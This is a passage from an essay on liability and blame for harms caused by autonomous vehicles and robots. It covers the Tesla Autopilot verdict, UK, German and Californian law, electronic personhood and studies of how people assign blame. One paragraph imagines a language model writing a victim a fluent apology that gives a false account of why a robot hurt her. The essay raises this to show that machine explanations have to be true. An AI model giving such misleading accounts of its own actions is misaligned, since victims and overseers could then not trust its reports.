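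The Commission also proposes restarting the final deadline for suing when a producer substantially modifies a product. This could apply to a robot whose maker replaced most of its software five years after selling it, though courts would have to decide when an update is substantial. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make final recommendations late that year. According to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU directive by 9 December 2026. Ruth's chances of compensation could therefore depend, at least for a while, on whether the robot hit her in Belfast or Liverpool.

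### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, removes a single defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a bystander had picked up the robot and thrown it at Ruth. The operator could say that the bystander's free choice caused her injury. Without AB 316, a company might try to make the same argument about its robot, describing it as an independent agent whose choices break the link between the company and the harm. Sparrow's comparison of programmers with the parents of grown-up children relies on a similar idea.

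AB 316 does not create strict liability. Ruth would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the company could still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The company could not argue that the robot had decided by itself to cut the corner, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen that it might. That argument would be weak because this kind of harm is so familiar.

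### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts have had few chances to apply these ideas to serious accidents because many cases settle. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* as the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

#### The crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road at all times. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62 mph.

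He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert. The Tesla went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

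McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that he knew it was his job to stop at signs, but that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

#### Arguments at trial

Benavides's estate and Angulo argued that Autopilot had several design defects. Tesla stated in its manual that its automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on almost anywhere, including the road where McGee crashed. Cadillac already had a system that worked only on approved roads, a restriction known as geofencing.

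They also said that Tesla monitored its drivers poorly. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattentive driving. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into Park and driving on. During the trip that ended in the crash, he had already been locked out once and received five audible warnings. The plaintiffs' third main complaint was that the car had detected the Tahoe but did not warn him or brake. They added that the name "Autopilot" and statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged drivers to rely on the system too much.

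In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on McGee. It pointed out that he was pressing the accelerator and that his hands had been on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because automatic brakes were designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not the side of one parked off the road. The software that detected the Tahoe was collecting data for future features and had no connection to the brakes, and connecting it might have made the car brake for things that weren't there. Tesla also said that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac had geofencing, which suited Cadillac's hands-free system but not Tesla's system.

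Before trial, Tesla had asked the judge to end the design-defect claim, arguing that McGee was the only cause of the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused, because an injury can have several legal causes, and none of them has to be the main one. The plaintiffs had enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that McGee would otherwise have paid more attention.

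Tesla's argument about the brakes seems strong, since it is hard to call a car defective for failing to do something no other car could do. Its argument about monitoring is weaker. Tesla had a record of McGee repeatedly misusing the system, and a longer lockout would not have required new technology. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee might have dropped his phone and looked for it even without Autopilot, as people do in ordinary cars. But the plaintiffs only had to persuade the jury that the design was probably a substantial cause of the crash, not that a better one would certainly have prevented it.

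#### The award

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, but compensation does, so the jury had to divide it. It also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and go beyond the victims' losses. Tesla's motion gives the totals and the amounts in the court's judgment:

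| | Jury's figure | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation, Benavides's side | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation, Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. The plaintiffs had also offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded, but Tesla refused. Fortune (2025) found the offer in a later court filing.

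Under the new European directive, a manufacturer's liability to a victim is not reduced when somebody else was also at fault, though the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that person. On the same findings, a European court applying the directive would hold Tesla liable for all $129 million in compensation. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

#### The appeal

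The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla's argument against punitive damages may be its best chance of reducing the award. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the plaintiffs must prove by clear and convincing evidence. In 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case about a fatal Autopilot crash, that the plaintiff could not even ask for punitive damages. The trial judge in *Benavides* thought the cases differed because the *Banner* court seemed to have had no evidence that Tesla knew about the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla says the evidence was essentially the same.

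Florida also normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla counts only its own share of the compensation, which gives a cap of $127.71 million and would reduce the total to about $170 million. The punitive award would be well within a cap of three times the full $129 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek.

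Business groups support Tesla too. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls massive liability for obvious human error an "innovation tax". It argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court liability encourages companies to make safer products.

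The Chamber's argument is stronger against the punitive damages than against the compensation. A company that pays for a third of the harm in a crash has no obvious reason to abandon a feature that prevents many other crashes. But if it has to pay far more than the harm it causes, it may drop features that are worth having. However, Fortune notes that many similar cases against Tesla had been dismissed or settled before trial. If many victims recover little, one very large award might bring the company's total payments closer to the total harm, though a jury that hears only one case would struggle to work out the right amount.

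In September 2026, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026). If the judges agree that McGee's recklessness was the only cause of the crash, Tesla will owe nothing.

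## Laws that name the responsible party in advance

More than seven years after George McGee's Tesla crashed in Key Largo, American courts still have not settled what Tesla owes. A legislature can avoid some of these disputes by deciding who will be responsible for a car's driving before allowing the car on the road. Whoever accepts that role is then responsible even if they did nothing wrong.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out such roles in detail, though most of the Act is not yet in force. The Act and a 2018 insurance law together divide responsibility among four parties.

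| Role | Who might hold it | What the role covers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The carmaker or the software developer | How the car drives when it drives itself, and whether it stays safe enough to do so |
| User-in-charge | The person in the driving seat of a car that may need a driver for part of the trip | Taking over on request, insurance, roadworthiness, children's seat belts, parking and tolls |
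| Licensed operator | A company that runs driverless taxis | Detecting and dealing with problems on journeys that have no user-in-charge |
| Insurer | The company that insures the car | Paying the victim first |

One company could be both the self-driving entity and the operator of a taxi fleet. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi has neither role.

### The careful and competent driver

The government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally, in stated places and conditions, without anyone monitoring it in order to step in. Neither Uber's test car in Tempe nor a Level 2 car like McGee's would have qualified. The Act does not protect a driver who wrongly believes that a car can drive itself.

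The Act requires only that the car be "acceptably" safe and have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. These aims could conflict. If cheap driverless taxis drew enough people off trains, there might be more crashes even though each car drove well.

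In June 2026 the Department for Transport published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department argues that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of such a driver, so the department proposes to judge a car by how well it controls its movements, deals with hazards, obeys traffic rules, interacts with other road users and adapts to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

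Inspectors can test behaviour before a car goes on sale, whereas measuring a reliable crash rate takes millions of miles of driving. But the department assumes that cars that behave well in these tests will be safer on the road. The car that killed the removal man could have passed all five parts of such a test, because no examiner would have thought of carrying a mirror across its path.

### One car, three problems

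Suppose the whole Act is in force and Owen buys a car that can drive itself on motorways. Its maker is the authorised self-driving entity. Owen is the user-in-charge while he sits in the driving seat and the car drives itself.

#### Speeding

The car misses a temporary sign and goes through roadworks at 60 mph instead of 50. Owen commits no offence, because a user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. Under the Act, the car's speeding is a "traffic infraction", something that would have been an offence if a person had been in control.

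The maker is not convicted of speeding either. The government can order it to prevent similar infractions or compensate other road users, or impose a financial penalty. It can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. An order to correct the fault is probably more useful than a speeding ticket, since every car with the same software may misread the same sign.

Owen has to prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time, so his defence may depend on the car's records. The Act allows the government to make companies collect and share such data. He would lose his immunity if he had tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it was not authorised to. He would still have to pay any toll on the road.

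#### A request to take over

Further on, the car approaches a stretch of road it cannot handle and signals Owen to take over. The Act calls this a transition demand. The car must give him enough time to prepare and take control, keep driving safely in the meantime, alert him when the time runs out, and deal safely with the situation if he does nothing.

Suppose Owen has 30 seconds to take over. If the car hits a motorcyclist after 20 seconds, he is immune and the maker faces any sanctions. If he takes over after 25 seconds and is far too close to a lorry, he is still immune for the results of the car's earlier driving, provided that he now drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

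If the user-in-charge has fallen asleep, his immunity ends after 30 seconds, even though he has not touched the wheel. The law then treats him as a driver who is asleep. He regains immunity only for an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed handover, for example if the car swerves into the next lane instead of stopping. According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge must stay awake and must not use a mobile phone.

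Under these rules, Jacinta, the driver in Porter's example, would have been immune from prosecution if her car had been authorised, because it asked her to take over too late for her to do anything before it hit the child.

The length of the transition period matters a great deal, but the Act does not specify it. A period based on average takeover times would be too short to protect slow drivers, since one driver in the simulator needed more than 25 seconds. The draft safety principles do not cover handovers, which the department intends to address in other rules.

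#### An uninsured journey

A week later, the car is driving itself when it hits a cyclist. If Owen has insurance, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to compensate her for an accident that the car caused, wholly or partly, while driving itself. She does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. If she was partly at fault, she receives less.

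The insurer can then claim from anyone else who is liable to her, such as the manufacturer of a defective part. It can pay engineers and lawyers for a long product liability case much more easily than an injured cyclist can. But it recovers nothing if no one else is legally liable, and people who buy insurance then bear the cost. The removal man's widow would receive compensation under this rule even if every engineer had been careful.

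The insurer must also cover Owen's injuries, unless the accident was wholly due to his negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. Its policy can exclude injuries he suffers because he failed to install an update that he should have known was critical for safety. The insurer would still have to pay the cyclist in that case, but could recover money from Owen if the policy allowed it.

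Suppose Owen had let his insurance lapse. He is responsible for that himself, because his immunity covers only the way the car drives. It is less clear who pays the cyclist. Under the 2018 Act, the owner of an uninsured car that causes an accident is liable only if the car belongs to the Crown or to a public body that is exempt from compulsory insurance. Owen's car belongs to neither, so the Act makes nobody liable to the cyclist.

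The cyclist would need another ground for suing Owen or the maker. Victims of uninsured drivers in Britain can usually claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, but it normally pays when an uninsured person is liable for the accident, and it is not obvious that Owen is. The scheme therefore leaves a gap that lawmakers could easily have foreseen, since people have always driven without insurance.

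### Journeys with nobody in charge

If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The explanatory notes compare the operator to a bus company. The operator has to know where its vehicles are, maintain them and insure them. Like the self-driving entity, it must be competent, financially sound and of good repute.

If a driverless taxi went through a red light, its maker would normally face orders and penalties. The maker would avoid them if the infraction resulted wholly from the operator's failure to follow the rules for operators. The word "wholly" should prevent many disputes between the two companies, because the maker cannot avoid sanctions by showing that the operator was partly at fault.

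Anyone who uses a vehicle on a road commits an offence unless a person is able to control it or it has both an authorised system and a licensed operator. If the vehicle kills somebody, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. People have a defence if they could not reasonably have known the facts.

### Telling the regulator the truth

A regulator will struggle to judge a car's safety if its maker hides the evidence. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the 2024 Act, found that existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter left gaps. The Act therefore makes it an offence for a self-driving entity or an operator to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information the government has required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the information would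 have warned about.

A company cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. Regulators may require each company to nominate a person to be responsible for its information. That person is guilty along with the company unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty if they agreed to the offence or connived in it.

These rules partly address the worry that fear of blame will not make companies careful if outsiders cannot see what they did. If a manager suppressed a tester's warning about mirrors to keep it from a regulator who had asked for such results, the manager would be committing a crime even if no car had yet hit anyone. The government could also have demanded the figures on remote assistance that seven American companies refused to give Senator Markey, though it would not have had to publish them.

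Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of accidents but, like the NTSB in America, will not decide who is to blame. Engineers may speak more freely to inspectors who are not trying to punish them.

### What is in force now

Owen's immunity, the roles, the sanctions and the offences of withholding information had not come into force by June 2026. The Department for Transport said in 2025 that it would implement the legislation in the second half of 2027, according to Auto Express's *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027*. The insurance rule has been in force since 2021, but covers only cars the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely.

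The main exception is a permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses, which began on 15 May 2026. London's first robotaxi service does not use it. The ride-hailing company Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under an ordinary minicab licence. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by that date. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that, under the minicab licence, a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reported in November that the cars would still have safety drivers.

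For now, the person in the driving seat in London is in much the same legal position as Rafaela Vasquez was in Tempe. If the software makes a mistake and the driver reacts too slowly, the driver could easily become a moral crumple zone.

From 7 January 2027, companies in the UK may market a vehicle using any of eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving", only if the government has listed or authorised the vehicle, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). "Autopilot" is not one of the eight. A broader offence of confusing drivers about what a car can do might cover that name, but it was not yet in force in July.

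### The German keeper and technical supervisor

Germany started from an older rule in its Road Traffic Act, which makes the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, strictly liable when the vehicle injures someone or damages property. The keeper is liable whether a person or a computer was driving. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside that nobody could have prevented. Compulsory insurance normally covers the cost.

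German lawmakers therefore had less need than British ones to write a new compensation rule for automated cars. They did raise the maximum a keeper must pay under strict liability for an accident that kills or injures several people, from 5 million euros to 10 million if an automated system was driving. A victim can recover more by proving that someone was at fault.

In 2021 Germany also passed a law for vehicles that need no driver within an approved area. The keeper of such a vehicle must provide a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the system remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. For example, the supervisor might approve crossing a solid line to get past a blocked road. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, and the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe state.

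The supervisor is liable only for fault, and the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too. This is sensible, because someone who sees a street through a camera for a few seconds should not have to pay for every accident there. Britain gives the equivalent job to a licensed operator, which can be a company, so it is easier to direct complaints about staffing and training to the organisation that makes those decisions.

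### Notices in California

California police could not easily deal with a moving violation by a car that had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees such a violation can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, as explained in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance* (2026) by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for these cars. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

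The notice is not a ticket and carries no fine, as Wheelfront points out. But the DMV said it will investigate each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer cannot correct the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). For a large fleet, that is a much more serious threat than a fine of a few hundred dollars. The DMV restricted Waymo's fleet in November by banning it from freeways, though it is not clear whether police notices played any part.

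A notice does not determine who compensates a victim. If one of Waymo's cars ran a red light in Los Angeles and hit someone, the notice might help show that the car had broken the law, but the victim would still need a settlement or a successful claim. Britain's insurance rule would help the victim much more.

Other American states have their own rules. The SELF DRIVE bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would set federal safety requirements but leave the states to decide who is liable for a crash. A bill with the same name passed the House in 2017 but never became law. If the new bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

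### Burdens without blame

Sparrow thought it would be unjust for an army simply to decide that an officer is responsible for an autonomous weapon, because the officer could not control what the weapon did. Someone could make a similar objection to the British scheme. If Owen's car kills a man because of a mirror that nobody could have foreseen, the maker's name on a government register is not evidence that it did anything wrong.

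Parliament can give a company a duty to explain, pay and make repairs, but it cannot make the company blameworthy by naming it. The register closes gaps in answerability and liability while leaving open whether anyone deserves blame.

Defenders of the scheme can reply that the company chose its role. It applied for authorisation knowing the burdens, could include their cost in the price of the car, and expected to profit. This resembles Gong's principle that responsibility should go to those who gave up control for their own benefit. But the company's acceptance seems to matter more than its profit, since a charity that volunteered to run a driverless minibus would have accepted the same duties.

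The reply is convincing for duties to repair a fault or to explain an accident. These fall on the company as an organisation, so they remain when its staff change. The reply is also fairly convincing for compensation, as long as the company can insure against the cost.

Naming the responsible party in advance does not justify punishing that party. The British Act is mostly consistent with this, because the sanctions for a traffic infraction are civil and the company can appeal against an unreasonable penalty. Prison sentences are for people who do something more, such as hiding evidence. But a regulator could still impose a large penalty for an infraction that even a careful company would not have prevented. Only ordering the company to correct the software would be fairer.

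The argument from acceptance is weaker for individuals. The person a company nominates to be responsible for its information has to consent, but an employee may find it hard to refuse the boss. A German technical supervisor works for a wage and does not share in the profits. Owen accepted his role by switching on a feature, perhaps without knowing that his immunity would end after 30 seconds. He deserves some blame if he was asleep, but very little if he was awake and trying to take over but needed 35 seconds. In that case, a longer transition period would protect him better than a consent form.

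## Whether the machine itself can bear responsibility

The British register lists only companies and people. Some philosophers and politicians would add the machine, either because it might one day deserve blame or because a court could make it a defendant. Neither reason depends on the other. A court can sell a ship to pay for a collision, though nobody thinks the ship did wrong. And a machine that deserved blame might own nothing, so suing it would be pointless.

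### What a machine would need to deserve blame

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for bearing responsibility. Two are the familiar control and knowledge conditions. The third is moral agency, the capacity to judge one's own choices as right or wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgments. Moral agency requires more than pursuing goals. A dog that scratches at the door wants to go out and believes that scratching will help, but it cannot judge whether damaging the door is wrong.

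The delivery robot that broke Ruth's hip may have slowed down for pedestrians on every other trip without understanding why it matters not to injure them. It may only have responded to a pattern in its camera images, like the program that learned to recognise snow instead of wolves. A robot that understood why injuries matter would also try to avoid them in situations unlike its training, for example by stopping for a person asleep under a blanket, and would give avoiding injury more weight than delivering on time.

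A responsible machine would also have to be able to answer for what it did. Philip Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if people can challenge its actions with reasons and get reasons in reply. List did not claim that any machine was conversable yet. Language models can now discuss the ethics of a decision fluently and at length, but the explanation also has to be true. Suppose the robot cut the corner because its route planner favoured short paths, and a language model attached to it then wrote Ruth an apology for misjudging the risk. However well written, the apology would give her a false explanation of what the robot did.

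It is harder to say what it means for a machine to care about a reason. On one view, caring is a matter of how something behaves and is organised, so a robot cares about Ruth's safety if it reliably gives up other goals to protect her. On another view, caring requires feeling, and blame makes sense only if its target could feel remorse. List's account fits the first view. He thinks something must be conscious to matter morally in its own right, but not to be responsible, so there could be machines that people could blame but could not wrong. Sparrow is closer to the second view, because he thinks only something that can suffer can be responsible.

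In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher doubts that robots can have the mental states that blame requires. One of his reasons is that the most successful programs, such as chess programs, do not work the way humans do and may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief or an intention. That reason is weaker now that many systems work through problems in words, though the words may not accurately show how a system reaches its result.

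### The comparison with companies

List's main argument that a machine could be responsible is that some companies already are. Economists explain what a company does by treating it as an agent with goals. List thinks that if no other explanation of its behaviour works as well, that is a provisional reason to believe the company really is an agent. This reasoning does not extend to a random crowd of pedestrians, because treating the crowd as having a goal does not help explain its behaviour.

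Some companies also seem to meet the condition of moral agency. Their ethics committees and compliance departments judge what the company may do and can change what it does. After the ferry disaster of 1987, the courts could have held the company itself responsible for its sloppy routines. If an organisation can bear responsibility, a responsible agent does not need a single brain. List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

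He does not argue that if no human is responsible, the machine must be. A hurricane that destroys a town does not become responsible just because no human is at fault.

A critic can object that a company understands reasons only because its members do, and a machine has no members. List replies that responsibility depends on whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, and that a machine might do so by other means. This reply shows that a responsible machine is possible. But the comparison is then poor evidence that engineers can build one, because a company starts with members who already understand reasons.

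List also has to explain why responsibility for a machine's actions would not simply belong to its makers. Like Sparrow, he compares the makers to the parents of grown-up children. This comparison does not suit a car with fixed software. List still holds that people who knowingly operate, authorise or design a machine can be responsible for what it does, and he denies that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer.

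Sparrow's requirement that a responsible agent be able to suffer would rule out companies as well as machines, so anyone who blames the ferry company itself has to reject it. But many people seem uneasy about blaming only a company. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis there were widespread calls to punish individual bankers, and fines on their banks did not satisfy the public.

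List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. In a reply to List, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because they are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. This seems right for cars. A driverless taxi that injures far fewer people than human drivers do should not have to stay off the road just because it cannot reason about ethics. List's alternative, a legal representative who accepts responsibility, is much closer to what Britain has chosen.

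### Electronic persons

A 2017 European Parliament report, which List quotes, recommended that the European Commission explore a legal status for robots. In the long run, "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become "electronic persons" with a duty to make good any damage they caused. Supporters compared this status to that of a company, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued, and did not want robots to have human rights.

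One attraction of electronic personhood was that each robot could have its own insurance. Suppose Ruth's robot is one of 1,000 electronic persons, which together injure two people a year at an average cost of $50,000 per injury. Insurers would need $100 a year for each robot, plus their own costs. Ruth would sue the robot, and its insurer would pay, even if nobody could work out which company was at fault. Insurers would have to pool the risk across robots, because $100 a year from a single robot would take 500 years to cover an average injury.

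If an autonomous system were made an "electronic person" with its own insurance, the operator would still pay the premiums and pass the cost on to its customers. Compulsory insurance can produce the same result without making the system a legal person. Britain already makes insurers pay for accidents that listed self-driving cars cause, although the cars are still property.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, in *Of, For, and By the People*, call legal personhood for machines "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They argue that electronic persons would be hard to hold accountable when they violated people's rights, and could shield the people behind them from liability. Suppose the law made a robot the only defendant and capped its insurance at $1 million. If the robot started a fire that did $3 million of damage, the victims would lose $2 million, however rich its operator was. The operator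 would also have less reason to pay for safer software.

List replies that directors are still responsible for what they do even though their company is a legal person, and that the same would hold for a robot's makers. This is a good answer about blame but a less reassuring one about compensation, because shareholders in a bankrupt company usually lose only what they invested. Whether electronic personality would shield anyone depends on whether victims could sue only the robot or also the companies behind it. If they could sue both, the companies would not be shielded, but most of the reason for making the robot a person would also be gone.

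List would give machines legal rights only if this served beings that matter in their own right, mainly humans. He suspects that such rights would not serve those beings while machines have only limited autonomy.

The EU never adopted electronic personality. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes a shift from reforming liability to regulating risks in advance. The new product liability directive aims to ensure that victims of a defective product can always sue some business in the supply chain, including one that sold another firm's product under its own name. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI.

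### A ship, a river and a program without an owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, just as it can give someone the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. A machine could then have a duty to pay for damage without a right to vote, and different machines could have different bundles.

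Leibo and colleagues use the law of the sea as one model. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies, so victims can sue the ship itself. If nobody comes forward to settle the claim, a court can seize and sell the ship or its cargo. Another model is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and the law reflects their duty to look after it. Leibo and colleagues think a community might one day feel a similar duty to an AI that had preserved its language and history for generations.

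One proposal applies maritime law to a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the program causes harm years later, there may be nobody left to sue. A court could instead seize the program's money or "arrest" its software, as it can arrest a ship. The program would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a public register or a cryptographic address, so that victims knew what they were suing.

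A ship is a good thing to seize because it is valuable and can be in only one place, whereas a program could keep very little money or have a second copy running in another country. The proposal also adds little for Ruth's robot or a driverless taxi, since these have owners. It might tempt people to release ownerless programs on purpose and leave victims to claim against whatever money the programs held. Anyone who did this could still be to blame for the harm, by the same reasoning as for the drunk driver, if an investigator could find them.

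Leibo and colleagues would reject a sharp distinction between legal and moral personhood, because they think communities confer both. A community can decide that a program must pay, but it is much harder to see how that decision could make the program guilty if it does not understand what it did.

### Whom people blame

Awad and Levine (2020) ran five experiments with several colleagues on how people divide blame between a human driver and an automated one. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. In the cases of most interest, one was a human and the other a machine. The car always killed at least one pedestrian. In some stories, the backup wrongly swerved off the main driver's safe course. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, so both were at fault.

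Participants then rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and, in the first three studies, for causing the death. When the driver was a machine, most of the studies had them rate either the car or its manufacturer. When only the backup was at fault, it received much more blame than the main driver, and whether the backup was a human or a machine made little difference. When both were at fault, the human received more blame in all five studies.

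| Study | Participants in the analysis | Type of story | Extra blame for the human when both were at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Simple description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Simple description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one person and five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | News report | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | News report | 2.6 points |

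Participants seem to have blamed the machine less without blaming the human more. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver received a blame score of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it behaved identically in both cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), also gives the scores for human drivers, which stayed between 73 and 78 whether the other driver was a human or a machine.

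The fifth study deserves the most weight, and it found only a small difference. Humans received more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups, so the direction seems fairly reliable, but a difference of 2.6 points only weakly supports Awad and Levine's warning that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* fit the pattern by putting most of the responsibility on the driver, but it also punished Tesla heavily.

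#### Later experiments

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found a much larger difference. Their 250 participants read about a car that had been driving itself without trouble until it met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not, and the car crashed. Participants rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower than the driver's.

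The driver in these stories was either paying attention, choosing a podcast or reading news on the car's screen, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them less for it. They also blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to look at the screen. These attitudes put drivers in a moral crumple zone. They are hard to defend if control matters to blame, because nobody chooses to let their mind wander after an hour of watching a car drive itself.

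Other research suggests that people respond to a more obvious loss of control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people hold humans less responsible as a vehicle becomes more automated, partly because the humans seem to have less control. Beckers and colleagues likewise cite studies in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the person inside had no way to override it. People may find it much easier to notice whether a driver has a brake pedal than whether the driver has time to use it.

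When there is only one driver, the results conflict. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people, and then another 317, stories in which either a human or a machine made a mistake and crashed. Overall, participants in both studies blamed the machine more for the same mistake, though in the second study the difference was unclear for simple situations. But in Awad and colleagues' second study, the human and the machine both scored about 76 when the only driver failed to avoid a pedestrian.

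Franklin and colleagues found that their participants expected machines to make more driving mistakes than humans, which counts against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. The participants may have thought that a machine should meet a higher standard before it is allowed on the road, which would be a reasonable view of a product.

### The retribution gap

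Danaher argues that when someone suffers a wrong, people want to punish whoever did it, in proportion to what that person deserves. He expects robots to cause more harm as they do more. The robots will not deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either, because the makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent. People will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. Strict liability or a public fund can ensure that victims receive money, but neither identifies anyone who deserves punishment.

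A strict believer in retribution could reply that this is not a gap, since no guilty person escapes. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unsatisfied desire to punish is dangerous anyway, because people may choose a scapegoat. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the desire itself with a debunking argument, which explains where an intuition comes from in a way that gives people less reason to trust it. Even if that argument succeeds, the removal man's widow may still want someone punished.

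#### Do the experiments support Danaher?

Danaher's evidence is mostly about people punishing other people. In experiments by Carlsmith and Darley, for example, participants paid more attention to what an offender deserved than to other reasons for punishment.

The driving experiments partly support him. Participants readily blamed machines, and in Awad and colleagues' second study they even gave the person inside a fully automated car, who had made no decision, a blame score of about 30 out of 100. But a high blame score does not show that anyone wanted punishment. Awad and Levine note that participants may have been thinking of the company, or may have used "blame" as people do when they blame a forest fire for driving them from their homes.

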